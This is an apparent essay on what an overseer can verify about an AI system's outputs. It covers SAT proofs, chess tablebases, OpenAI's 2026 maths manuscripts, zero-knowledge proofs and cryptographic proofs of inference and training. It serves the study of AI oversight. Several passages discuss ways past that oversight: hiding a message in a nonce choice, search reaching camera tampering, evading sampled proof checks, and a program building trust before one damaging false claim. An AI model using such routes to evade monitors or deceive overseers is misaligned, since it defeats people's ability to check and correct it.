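The digital currency Bitcoin pays people to find short certificates. To add a block of transactions to the public record, a miner has to find a number, called a nonce, that makes the block's double SHA-256 hash fall below a target. No known method does much better than trying one value after another. The network expresses the target as a difficulty D, and finding a valid nonce takes about 2^32 × D tries on average. D passed 10^14 in 2024, so finding a nonce then took about 4.3 × 10^23 tries on average, whereas checking one takes two hashes.

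A nonce is valid if it gives the block a hash below the target, so an overseer with the block and its nonce can fully explain why the nonce is valid without knowing about the failed tries. The overseer can also use the rarity of valid nonces to estimate how much work the search took. But it can't tell whether the miner rejected other valid nonces first. A miner could hide a secret message by waiting for a valid nonce whose last ten bits matched it, which would take about 1,000 times the work.

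Mathematicians use certificates too. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) gives a way to divide the numbers from 1 to 207 into five classes so that no class contains two different numbers and their sum. There are about 5 × 10^144 ways to divide 207 numbers into five classes, but a reader can check this one by going through the 10,609 pairs of different numbers whose sum is at most 207. This division proves that 207 is possible, but it doesn't settle whether 208 is. If 208 is impossible, a list of classes can't prove it.

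### Proofs by exhaustion

A search that proves something impossible has to account for every case. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) gives a small example, in which the numbers 1 to 5 must each be coloured red or blue with no a + b = c in a single colour. This is a stricter version of the problem because a and b may be equal. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. Starting with a blue 1 only swaps the colours, so two colours are enough for the numbers up to 4 but not up to 5.

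With five colours the limit is 160. A computer can find a colouring of 1 to 160 in less than a minute. Ruling out every colouring of 1 to 161 took Heule more than 14 CPU-years.

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, had already used this approach on a problem for which the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Graham asked whether all the whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither part contains a triple. The answer is no, because this stops being possible once the numbers reach 7,825.

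There are more than 10^2,355 ways to divide 7,825 numbers into two parts, so the researchers couldn't try them separately. Their search went like this:

1. They gave each number a variable that is true if the number is in one part and false if it is in the other. Each triple then imposes two constraints, one saying that at least one of its numbers is in the first part and the other that at least one is in the second.
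2. They removed triples that can't cause trouble. If a number occurs in only one triple, for example, it can always go wherever that triple needs it. This left 3,745 numbers.
3. They split the problem into a million cases, each of which fixed the positions of between 12 and 49 numbers.
4. In each case, a SAT solver (a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of constraints) derived further constraints until it reached a contradiction, and it wrote down every constraint it derived.

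A separate program then checked each new constraint in this record, using a routine calculation to confirm that adding it couldn't make a solvable problem unsolvable. Since the record ends in a contradiction, the original problem had no solution.

| | Pythagorean triples | Schur number five |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 1 to 7,824, in two parts | 1 to 160, in five colours |
| Time to search | about 4 CPU-years | over 14 CPU-years |
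| Size of the proof | almost 200 terabytes | over 2,000 terabytes |
| Time to check | about 1.8 CPU-years | about 36 CPU-years |

Few people could download the 200-terabyte proof, so Heule and his co-authors published a 68-gigabyte list of cases from which anyone can regenerate it in about 13,000 CPU-hours.

### What a reader of such a proof has to trust

The checking program could contain a mistake. Heule checked the Schur proof with a program that had been formally proved correct, and *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) did the same for a regenerated version of the Pythagorean proof. The Pythagorean check took 2,608 CPU-days, about five times as long as regenerating the proof, and needed the proof in a more detailed format, which filled 389 terabytes.

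Even then, the result holds only if the formula correctly expresses the problem. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) lists three things that readers of a solver's proof must trust to be correct: the encoding, the program that implements it and the checker. According to the paper, the encoding's correctness cannot be formally guaranteed, since no program can compare a formula with what somebody meant to ask. Readers can still inspect the encoding themselves. For the Pythagorean problem, a 19-line program generated the formula.

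Some researchers add a second encoder. *Erdős-Gyárfás Balanced Five-Colorings* (2026) reports an exhaustive search of a graph-colouring problem in which an independent program rebuilt the constraints from their definitions. The paper acknowledges that neither this program nor the certificate checker has been formally proved correct.

An overseer with three times the computation of C could check the Schur proof, since checking took 36 CPU-years, about 2.6 times the 14 used for the search. Having confirmed every step, it would have a complete justification for the theorem and be as sure of it as C could be, but it would not have a reason that any person could follow. Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. At 2,000 bytes a page, the Pythagorean proof fills 100 billion pages, which would take 190,000 years to read at one page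 a minute.

### When only the verdict survives

A chess endgame tablebase gives the correct result for every position with a few pieces. Programmers build one by working backwards from checkmate. They mark each checkmate as lost for the player to move. They then mark a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. They repeat this step until nothing changes, and any positions still unmarked are draws. For king and rook against king there are at most 64³ × 2 = 524,288 positions, and the longest win takes 16 moves.

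Beginners learn that ending without a table, by using the rook to shut the opposing king into a shrinking box and bringing up their own king. This plan briefly explains most of the moves. For some other endings, nobody has found a similarly short explanation. In 1991 the computer scientist Lewis Stiller found that a king, rook and knight can need 243 moves to force a decisive capture against a king and two knights.

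The only reason the table gives for the first of those moves is that it leads to a position won in 242 more, and the same goes for the next move. A full justification has to answer every defence at every stage, and may have to cover a large part of the ending's 100 billion or so positions. A shorter justification may exist, but there is no guarantee that it does.

An overseer with the whole table can check it by comparing each position's value with the values one move away, so the table works like a proof by exhaustion. If a program has kept only "won in 243", the overseer can't do this and needs other evidence, such as a cryptographic proof that someone ran the search correctly.

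To decide how to split the problem, the program used in the Pythagorean search scored each possible split with a formula containing three adjustable constants. With the standard values of 0.1, 25 and 3.3, the researchers estimated that the search would take 300,000 CPU-hours. They adjusted the constants by hand to 8, 550 and 25, and the search took 35,000. On five randomly chosen cases, the new values were faster every time. This is good evidence that the new values work on this problem, but it doesn't explain why, so an overseer would have little idea whether they would work on a different problem. The missing explanation is harmless here, because a bad split only wastes time and the checker would still catch a false proof.

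Failing to understand a search's result is more dangerous when the search chooses actions. In the comments under Christiano's post on reward engineering, a reader suggested that an overseer could ask how much it would approve of an action if it had thought of the action itself. The overseer might miss some bad consequences, the reader argued, but it would also miss them when making its own decisions. Christiano replied that people who make sophisticated decisions themselves understand why those decisions work, unless they find a great action by chance or run a really powerful search. He thought such searches were scary for the same reason as an agent that knows more than its overseer.

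A search keeps whatever scores best, so it can find an output that works without anyone understanding why, even the person who ran it. A search through plans could therefore end in camera tampering. Another participant added that a system trained to reproduce the search's output would have to learn facts that let it find the same action with far less computation. An overseer who had those facts might be able to tell that the action was bad.

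### Recovering a shorter reason afterwards

Heule and his co-authors did find part of a reason for the Pythagorean result. Once they had fixed the position of one number to stop the two parts from being interchangeable, 2,304 numbers turned out to be in the same part in every valid division of 1 to 7,824. Two of these, 5,180 and 5,865, are always in one part, while 625 and 7,800 are always in the other. But

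5,180² + 5,865² = 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²,

so 7,825 can't go in either part.

Anyone with a calculator can follow this argument, but it relies on the four numbers always being where they are, and the only known justification for that is another large computation. The researchers left open whether the theorem has a proof that people could read.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for reasons for AlphaZero's moves that were shorter than the search behind them. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it chooses moves using a neural network and a search through continuations. The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations that distinguished lines of play the search selected from those it rejected. They kept only concepts that seemed new compared with human games and that another network could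 learn from example positions.

Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and tried new positions. All four improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people don't yet have but can learn.

Only four grandmasters took part, and some of their improvement could have come from practice. A larger study could include a control group that works on similar positions without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The results also cover only positions chosen to illustrate the concepts, not the grandmasters' play in general. And because the researchers first discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn, the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable. It suggests that people can learn the reasons behind some search results, though perhaps not those behind a 243-move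 win.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. The average result used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

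Many of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports such proofs for the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. Readers can be confident that these formal statements are true, but they still have to confirm that each one matches the original problem. Nobody had yet done this when *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release four days later. That review also counts 78 of the 372 results as counterexamples. Some are short certificates, but others need a long proof that they have the claimed property.

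Without a Lean proof, readers have to depend on experts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

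He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The failures matter because a search that keeps whatever looks like a proof will also keep convincing mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the model correctly solved 300 of 4,000 problems and produced a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the rest. Then 74 of its 374 apparent solutions, about one in five, would be wrong.

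Readers can check a Lean proof without knowing how the model found the argument, but they can't learn that from the proof. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland recommends treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model to replicate the results.

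Outsiders have the conclusion of another OpenAI result but not the proof. On 26 October the company announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of a Millennium Prize problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI was withholding it while a committee of five physicists decided what to do.

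### The cost of the Erdős solutions

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has published more about its failures. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 significant unsolved problems from those posed or studied by Paul Erdős. A system had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with one attempt and a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five:

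| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful attempts cost less than $5,500 in total. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, and most of that went to problems Astra never solved.

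The failures don't make these five results any less certain. Like the lock in the earlier password example, the proof checker accepts only a correct answer, which here is a proof of the exact statement Epoch AI supplied. A proof from the hundredth attempt is therefore as good as one from the first. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that readers have to trust the core of Lean, the checker and the isolated environment it runs in. They also have to trust the formal statements. Of the 68 statements, 50 came from an existing library, and Bloom reviewed those that Epoch AI had produced with AI. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, many of them in OpenAI's release.

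### A checked proof and an understood one

When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about distances between points, the written proof was 18 pages long. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite. A mathematician who already understands that result can learn from the 18 pages why the conjecture is false, while the Lean version is useful mostly for checking the proof. The Pythagorean triples result has no known proof short enough to explain in this way why it is true.

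Even when a proof has both a written and a formal version, the two may not contain the same argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, using the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a written proof based on the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. At x = 0 this factorisation equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. The chatbot instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof, but the written proof was still wrong.

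They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem, about the equations of fluid flow. In one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result is weaker because it needs five. Bastounis and his co-authors don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who study the paper are trying to understand an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

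Some of the October manuscripts are hard to understand. Infobae reports that a colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, couldn't follow the one about a favourite problem of his. If a manuscript like that has a Lean proof, mathematicians can safely use the theorem in their own work. But unless they understand the proof, they may not be able to say which of the theorem's assumptions are essential or whether the method would solve a related problem.

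Checking a proof also doesn't show where its ideas came from. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten earlier results from the company's models. According to Scientific American, experts who read the nearly 250-page paper said that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. Lean accepts a valid proof whether or not its argument is borrowed, so it took people who knew the literature to notice the missing credit.

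## What can an overseer establish without rederiving the fact?

When a program gives the overseer a certificate, such as the factors of a number or the preimage of a hash, the overseer can be sure of the claim without other evidence. Some programs have to keep the certificate secret, even from the overseer. A bank's program, for example, may hold the factors of the bank's encryption key. Other facts, such as the opening date of the village bridge, have no certificate. Without a certificate, the overseer needs weaker evidence, and the strongest kind is a proof that the program holds the fact.

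### Proving a claim without giving away the certificate

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) described proofs in which a prover makes a claim and a verifier tests it with random questions, accepting a tiny risk of error. In oversight, the program is the prover and the overseer is the verifier.

One of their examples concerns square numbers. Dividing a square by 21 leaves a remainder of 1, 4 or 16, leaving aside numbers that share a factor with 21. So 5 isn't a square modulo 21. If the modulus has 2,048 bits and unknown factors, nobody knows a fast way to recognise every non-square. A program that has the factors can do it easily. It could prove its claim by revealing them, but it can also answer questions like this:

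- The overseer secretly picks a number z, tosses a coin, and sends the remainder of either z² or 5z² on division by 21. If z is 2, the overseer sends 4 or 20.
- The program says which of the two it received. It can tell because 4 is a square and 20 isn't.

If 5 were a square, 5z² would be a square too, and the program could only guess. It would have about one chance in a million of answering 20 questions correctly.

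An overseer who follows the rules already knows the right answer to every question, so the program's answers reveal nothing about the factors. Goldwasser and colleagues built their definition on this idea, calling a proof zero-knowledge if, when the claim is true, the verifier could have produced everything it sees without the prover's help.

The definition also has to cover verifiers who cheat. In the simple version above, an overseer could send any number and learn from the reply whether that number is a square. In the repaired version, the overseer must first show that it knows how it built its question.

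Goldwasser and colleagues also mention a later result by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, every claim with a quickly checkable certificate has a zero-knowledge proof. The bank's program could therefore prove that its key has a prime factor ending in 3 without revealing any other digit.

### Proving that a program knows a secret

An overseer who cares about what else a program could do may want to know whether it holds a particular secret. In 1989 the cryptographer Claus Schnorr published a short protocol for checking this.

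This example uses remainders on division by 23. The powers of 2 return to 1 after 11 steps, because 2^11 = 2,048 = 89 × 23 + 1. The program's secret is the exponent 7, and the public value is 13, the remainder of 2^7 = 128. Anyone can recover 7 from 13 by trying all 11 exponents. With a modulus of thousands of bits and a suitable base, no known method can feasibly recover the exponent on an ordinary computer.

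1. The program picks a random number, 3, and sends the commitment 2^3 = 8.
2. The overseer sends a random challenge, 4.
3. The program multiplies the challenge by its secret and adds its random number, which gives 3 + 4 × 7 = 31. It sends the remainder on division by 11, which is 9.
4. The overseer checks that 2^9 and 8 × 13^4 leave the same remainder on division by 23. The first is 512, which leaves 6. In the second, 13^4 leaves 18, and 8 × 18 = 144 also leaves 6.

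The two sides agree because 2^(3 + 4 × 7) is 2^3 × (2^7)^4, and 2^7 leaves the public value, 13.

The overseer could have written the same conversation alone by choosing the challenge 4 and the response 9 first, then solving for the commitment, 6 ÷ 18 modulo 23. Dividing by 18 means multiplying by 9, because 18 × 9 = 162 leaves a remainder of 1. Then 6 × 9 = 54 leaves a remainder of 8, so the commitment is 8. An overseer who picks challenges at random therefore learns nothing about the secret from the finished transcript. The transcript also proves nothing to a third party, who can't tell whether any program took part.

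The overseer itself has better evidence, because it knows that the commitment came before the challenge. A program without the secret could use the same trick to prepare for one challenge, but it would have only a one in 11 chance of getting it. It would pass ten rounds about once in 26 billion attempts. Real systems draw the challenge from such a large range that one round is enough. Similar protocols exist for other secrets, such as the root of a number modulo N (Villar, 2025, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Notes*).

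### Rerunning the program from a saved state

Suppose the overseer saved a copy of the program's state just after the program sent the commitment 8. The overseer restores the copy and sends 6 instead of 4. The program still has 3 as its random number, so it computes 3 + 6 × 7 = 45 and sends the remainder on division by 11, which is 1.

Writing r for the random number and x for the secret, the overseer now has two equations modulo 11:

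r + 4x = 9 and r + 6x = 1.

Subtracting the second from the first removes r and leaves (4 − 6)x = 9 − 1, so

x = (9 − 1) ÷ (4 − 6) = 8 ÷ (−2) = −4,

which is 7 modulo 11.

An overseer can learn that the program knows the secret by conversing with it, but must rerun the program from a saved state to learn the secret itself. People who run an AI system on their own machines can usually rerun it this way. But neither method shows why the program used the secret. If 7 was the key to someone's account, the program may have been making a payment for the owner or stealing from them, and the conversation would look the same in either case.

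Cryptographers also use the second method to define what a program knows. In *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich (1992) say that a prover knows a secret if an efficient procedure, called the extractor, can recover the secret from the prover's replies. The extractor doesn't receive the prover's private data, but it can ask for different continuations of the same conversation, as the overseer did by restoring the saved state.

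Some programs convince the verifier only some of the time, so the definition sets a time limit that depends on how often they succeed. Let p be the probability that the program convinces the verifier, and let κ be the knowledge error, which is roughly the chance of convincing it without knowing the secret. Whenever p is greater than κ, the extractor must find the secret in an expected number of steps of at most

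|x|^c ÷ (p − κ),

where |x| here is the length of the public input and c is a constant.

In the small Schnorr example, κ is 1/11, so 1 ÷ (p − κ) is 1.1 for a program that always succeeds. For a program that succeeds 10% of the time, only slightly more often than a bluffer, it is 110, so the extractor may take 100 times as long. Bellare and Goldreich argue that earlier definitions required too little of the extractor when the prover rarely succeeds. They also prove that repeating a protocol m times reduces the knowledge error to about κ^m.

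If the proof is zero-knowledge, the extractor can't find the secret from a single conversation. The verifier could have written that conversation itself, so if one were enough, the verifier could find the secret without the program.

This is a much more exact account of knowledge than Christiano's "reasonable" ascription, because it limits the interpreter's work to what an efficient extractor can do. It is also much narrower, since it applies only to programs that take part in a suitable protocol and to secrets that somebody can check. A program that uses its secret to decrypt messages may never answer a challenge, and the date of the bridge isn't a secret of this kind.

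### Committing to the training data

When a model gives 14 May 1887 as a bridge's opening date, the overseer can see what date the model stores but has no evidence of where it came from. A developer can provide some evidence by committing to the training data in advance.

The usual tool is a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every document, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would take 32 rounds. The overseer keeps only the final hash, which is 32 bytes, instead of 100 gigabytes of separate hashes. If a question about the bridge arises, the developer shows the letter and the neighbouring hash from each round, about a kilobyte in all. The overseer uses these to recompute the final hash and compares it with the stored one. If the developer had changed the letter's date to 15 May, the two hashes would differ.

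This proves that the letter was in the collection when the developer made the commitment, but not that the model trained on that collection. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to the data and the weights and then proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the data and weights. Without seeing the documents, an overseer might ask how many of them mention both the bridge and 14 May.

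A training record needs protection against forgery. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) points out that a developer could present the finished weights as the starting weights, making it look as if training had changed nothing. Committing to the starting weights before training begins prevents this.

### What the proofs cost

An overseer who has the model's weights can check an answer by running the model again. Cryptographic proofs are mainly for overseers who can't do this, such as customers of a company that keeps its weights private. The company turns the model's calculations into a huge set of equations between whole numbers and proves that they all hold.

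*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares the resources such proofs require. The table combines some of its figures with results from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The systems ran on different hardware with different settings, so the comparison is rough.

| What the proof covers | Parameters | Proving time | Source |
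|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
| One sequence of 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | Solberg |
| One step of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
| One step of fine-tuning, with a record of the data | not given | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds | *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* |
| A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |

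Proofs of inference became much faster during 2026. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described them as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. By November, Solberg reported proofs that took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and cost 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes as a concurrent system, covers a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. It proves about 111 tokens a second on one H100 GPU when handling 24 windows of text at a time. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts the proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary deployment takes to process the prompt. The two ratios use different baselines, so they don't show which system is faster.

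FlashProve hides a model's weights, but Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that they would leak a private model's weights after about 20,000 uses, and so recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

Both systems prove the behaviour of a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary floating-point results can change with details such as the order of additions. The conversion alters some answers. In one test, Solberg's version and the original model agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. A proof that the converted model gives 14 May therefore doesn't guarantee that the original gives the same date.

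An overseer can reduce the computation needed by checking only a sample of a run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes committing to all the intermediate values of a run and revealing only those along selected paths through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older system took 388 seconds to produce a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model. The guarantee is weaker because most of the calculation is not checked.

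Song also checks samples, and describes what the checks can miss. At the default settings, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Song adds that a valid proof shows the company has a record of a suitable computation, but not which machine carried it out.

Even a complete proof of inference establishes only that particular weights produce the output "14 May", which an overseer who could run the model already knew. It doesn't answer the original questions about the bridge.

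### Proving a whole training run

Training is much harder to prove, because the proof has to cover every update to the weights. Xia and colleagues studied a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model, and report that proving one step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. At the lower proving time per step reported in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, 10,000 steps would need about two days of proving. Anyone could then check the final proof in 181 milliseconds.

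Nobody has proved the full training of a leading language model. Liang and colleagues cite a system called Kaizen, which takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a much smaller image network. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) cites an earlier estimate that proving a frontier training run would multiply the computation required by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a 100-day run would take about 137,000 years on the same computer cluster.

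If C's computation includes training, Christiano's overseer, A, might avoid this burden by repeating the training, since three times C's computation is enough for that. Most outside overseers have neither the hardware nor the access. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) notes that developers are unlikely to hand over their data and weights. An exact repeat also requires the original run to be deterministic, which training on GPUs normally isn't.

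Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking selected steps instead. The developer commits in advance to the data, the starting weights and the model's design, then publishes hashes of intermediate results during training. A device on the network separately records the messages between machines, because a developer could otherwise publish consistent hashes for calculations it never ran. The auditor picks steps, and the developer repeats them and proves that the results match.

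They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly to make the calculations repeatable. The proofs would be a separate expense. They expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems, so these figures are projections for a planned system.

Checking random samples catches widespread falsification more reliably than rare falsification. If a developer falsified 1% of the steps, an auditor who checked 300 random ones would catch at least one false step about 95% of the time. But a developer who wanted to plant a false date might need to falsify only a few steps. If one step in a million contained a forged letter, the same 300 checks would have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of finding it.

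In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them without having to prove how it was trained. Because the auditor chooses the questions after the commitment, the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The overseer gets a trustworthy record of how often the model is right on questions the auditor can mark, but can't tell from it how the model acquired a fact.

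Even a complete proof of training wouldn't show whether the letter's date was right or which document led the model to its answer. Training-data attribution is an attempt to solve the second problem.

### Trusting a record of past successes

An overseer with no certificate or useful provenance for a fact may still know how often the program has been right before. In an online discussion of universality, Christiano said that an overseer may rely on an intuition simply "because it works". His example was the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who wrote down thousands of results, mostly without proofs.

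Suppose a mathematician proves several of Ramanujan's claims and comes to trust his intuition, which also produces claims the mathematician can't prove. Christiano thought the successes could justify believing these too, but only if "his claims are true" was more probable before any checking than "his claims are true only where I can check them".

To see why, consider three hypotheses about a program that makes mathematical claims:

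- **True in general:** all its claims are true.
- **True where checkable:** the claims that the overseer can check are true, and so are half of the others.
- **Luck:** every claim has a 50% chance of being true.

These three hypotheses have assumed starting probabilities of 6%, 4% and 90%. After each successful check, Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the chance of success under that hypothesis, then rescales the three to add up to 100%. Success is certain under the first two hypotheses, so only luck becomes less likely relative to the others.

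| Checks, all successful | True in general | True where checkable | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 4% | 90% |
| 5 | 46.8% | 31.2% | 22.0% |
| 10 | 59.5% | 39.7% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 60.0% | 40.0% | under 0.001% |

The ratio between the first two hypotheses is 3 to 2 in every row, and a million more successes would leave it there. The overseer's confidence in an unchecked claim rises from 53% to

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%,

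and further checks of this kind can't take it any higher. If the first two starting probabilities were the other way round, "true where checkable" would stay ahead however many checks succeeded.

### The 50% objection

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, objected that the second hypothesis could keep a probability of almost 50%. This didn't seem safe to him, especially if a scheme has to rely on many such judgements, and he asked whether the overseer needed to make the probability negligible. Suppose a scheme depends on ten programs, and each independently has an even chance of being reliable in general. The chance that all ten are reliable is then 1 in 1,024. To raise that chance to 99%, the overseer would need to be about 99.9% sure of each program.

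Christiano replied by asking where the 50% came from. It can't come from the checks, because they don't change the ratio between the two hypotheses' probabilities. The second hypothesis adds a condition about what the overseer can check, which is a reason to consider it less likely. If that condition took ten extra bits to describe, and each bit halved a hypothesis's starting probability, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 in favour of "true in general".

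This defence works better for Ramanujan than for a trained model, because his mathematics did not depend on which theorems a later reader could prove. But training that rewards a model for claims that pass an overseer's checks may favour a model that has learned what passes, as in Friedl and colleagues' example of the engineer who labels code. Dai's figure may therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on the program.

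An overseer can sometimes tell the hypotheses apart by later checking a claim that seemed uncheckable when the program made it. Mathematicians proved many of Ramanujan's results decades after his death, and those proofs are better evidence for his other claims than results his contemporaries could have checked immediately. The test is weaker if the program can predict which claims the overseer will eventually check.

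Christiano's other reply was that a program whose claims are true only where someone checks them is probably not catastrophic, but becomes so if it is trying to push the system off course. In the example above, a program of the second kind gets half of its unchecked claims wrong, at random. A program that tells the truth to earn trust can have the same perfect record on checked claims, then make its one false claim when it will do the most damage.

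Christiano regarded this as the hard case, because something is going on inside the program that its outputs don't reveal. To dominate the program, the overseer has to know about the plan, which it won't learn from a record of true claims.

Dai then asked whether an overseer only needs to understand a model well enough to rule out anything malign, which might be much easier than understanding it fully. Christiano said the overseer has to know whatever facts the model has learned, harmful or not, but this still requires less than full understanding. He gave the example of linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data. Running a regression is much easier than designing the formula by hand, but he thought the resulting formula probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks.

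## Could training produce a network whose reasons exist but cannot be found?

In most of the cryptographic examples, a program contains a hidden fact because somebody started from the answer, for example by choosing two primes and multiplying them. Nobody chooses a neural network's weights this way. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts them in small steps that reduce the network's error on training examples. Whether the cryptographic examples apply to trained networks therefore depends on what gradient descent can find and whether an overseer can find the reasons behind it.

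In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano hoped that the overseer's search would not be much harder than the original search. For example, to learn about Alice and Bob from the program that simulates a room atom by atom, the overseer needs a "bridging" hypothesis, a rule that connects arrangements of atoms with facts about people. If a search selected the simulation because it explained such facts, the simulation must already encode part of the connection. Finding the rest might then be only slightly harder than finding the simulation was. In 2016 Christiano had been more worried, because training shapes a network's internals to perform its task, without regard for whoever has to explain them.

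### What gradient descent can't learn from examples

Suppose training rewards a network for producing a string with a particular SHA-256 hash. Gradient descent needs some sign that one wrong answer is better than another. But a string that differs from the preimage by a single bit has a completely different hash, so a near miss looks no better than any other wrong answer, and the network could only guess.

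*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989), by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant, shows why studying many examples of what the factors make possible doesn't help a network learn factoring. A toy version of RSA with the public key N = 33 and exponent 3 illustrates the argument. Anyone can encrypt the number 5 by cubing it and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 26. The learner must tell from an encrypted number whether the original was odd or even.

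Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can work out the decryption exponent, 7. Since 26^7 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, the answer for 26 is "odd". A short program containing the number 7 therefore does the task perfectly. The learner has only examples, such as "26, odd" and "8, even", which anyone with the public key can make in any quantity by cubing numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 33. If a fast learning method could turn such examples into a program that does noticeably better than guessing, anyone could use it to attack the encryption. So if RSA is secure for large N, no such method exists.

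This limit applies to gradient descent too, however the network is built, as long as the training run is feasible. Kearns and Valiant proved that it holds even for quite simple kinds of function, assuming that problems such as factoring are hard.

A network could still acquire the factors of a particular 2,048-bit number by memorising them from its training data or getting them from a tool. It could also find the factors of a much smaller number by searching for them while answering. The overseer could look for the source in the training text, the tool's log or the trace of the search. Training is much less likely to produce the factors of a 2,048-bit number without any such source, because that would require a practical method of factoring that nobody knows.

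Hard-to-explain structure could still arise without any secret number. Gradient descent might build it gradually because each step improves the network's predictions. Christiano suggests, for example, that training could find the Fermat test this way.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

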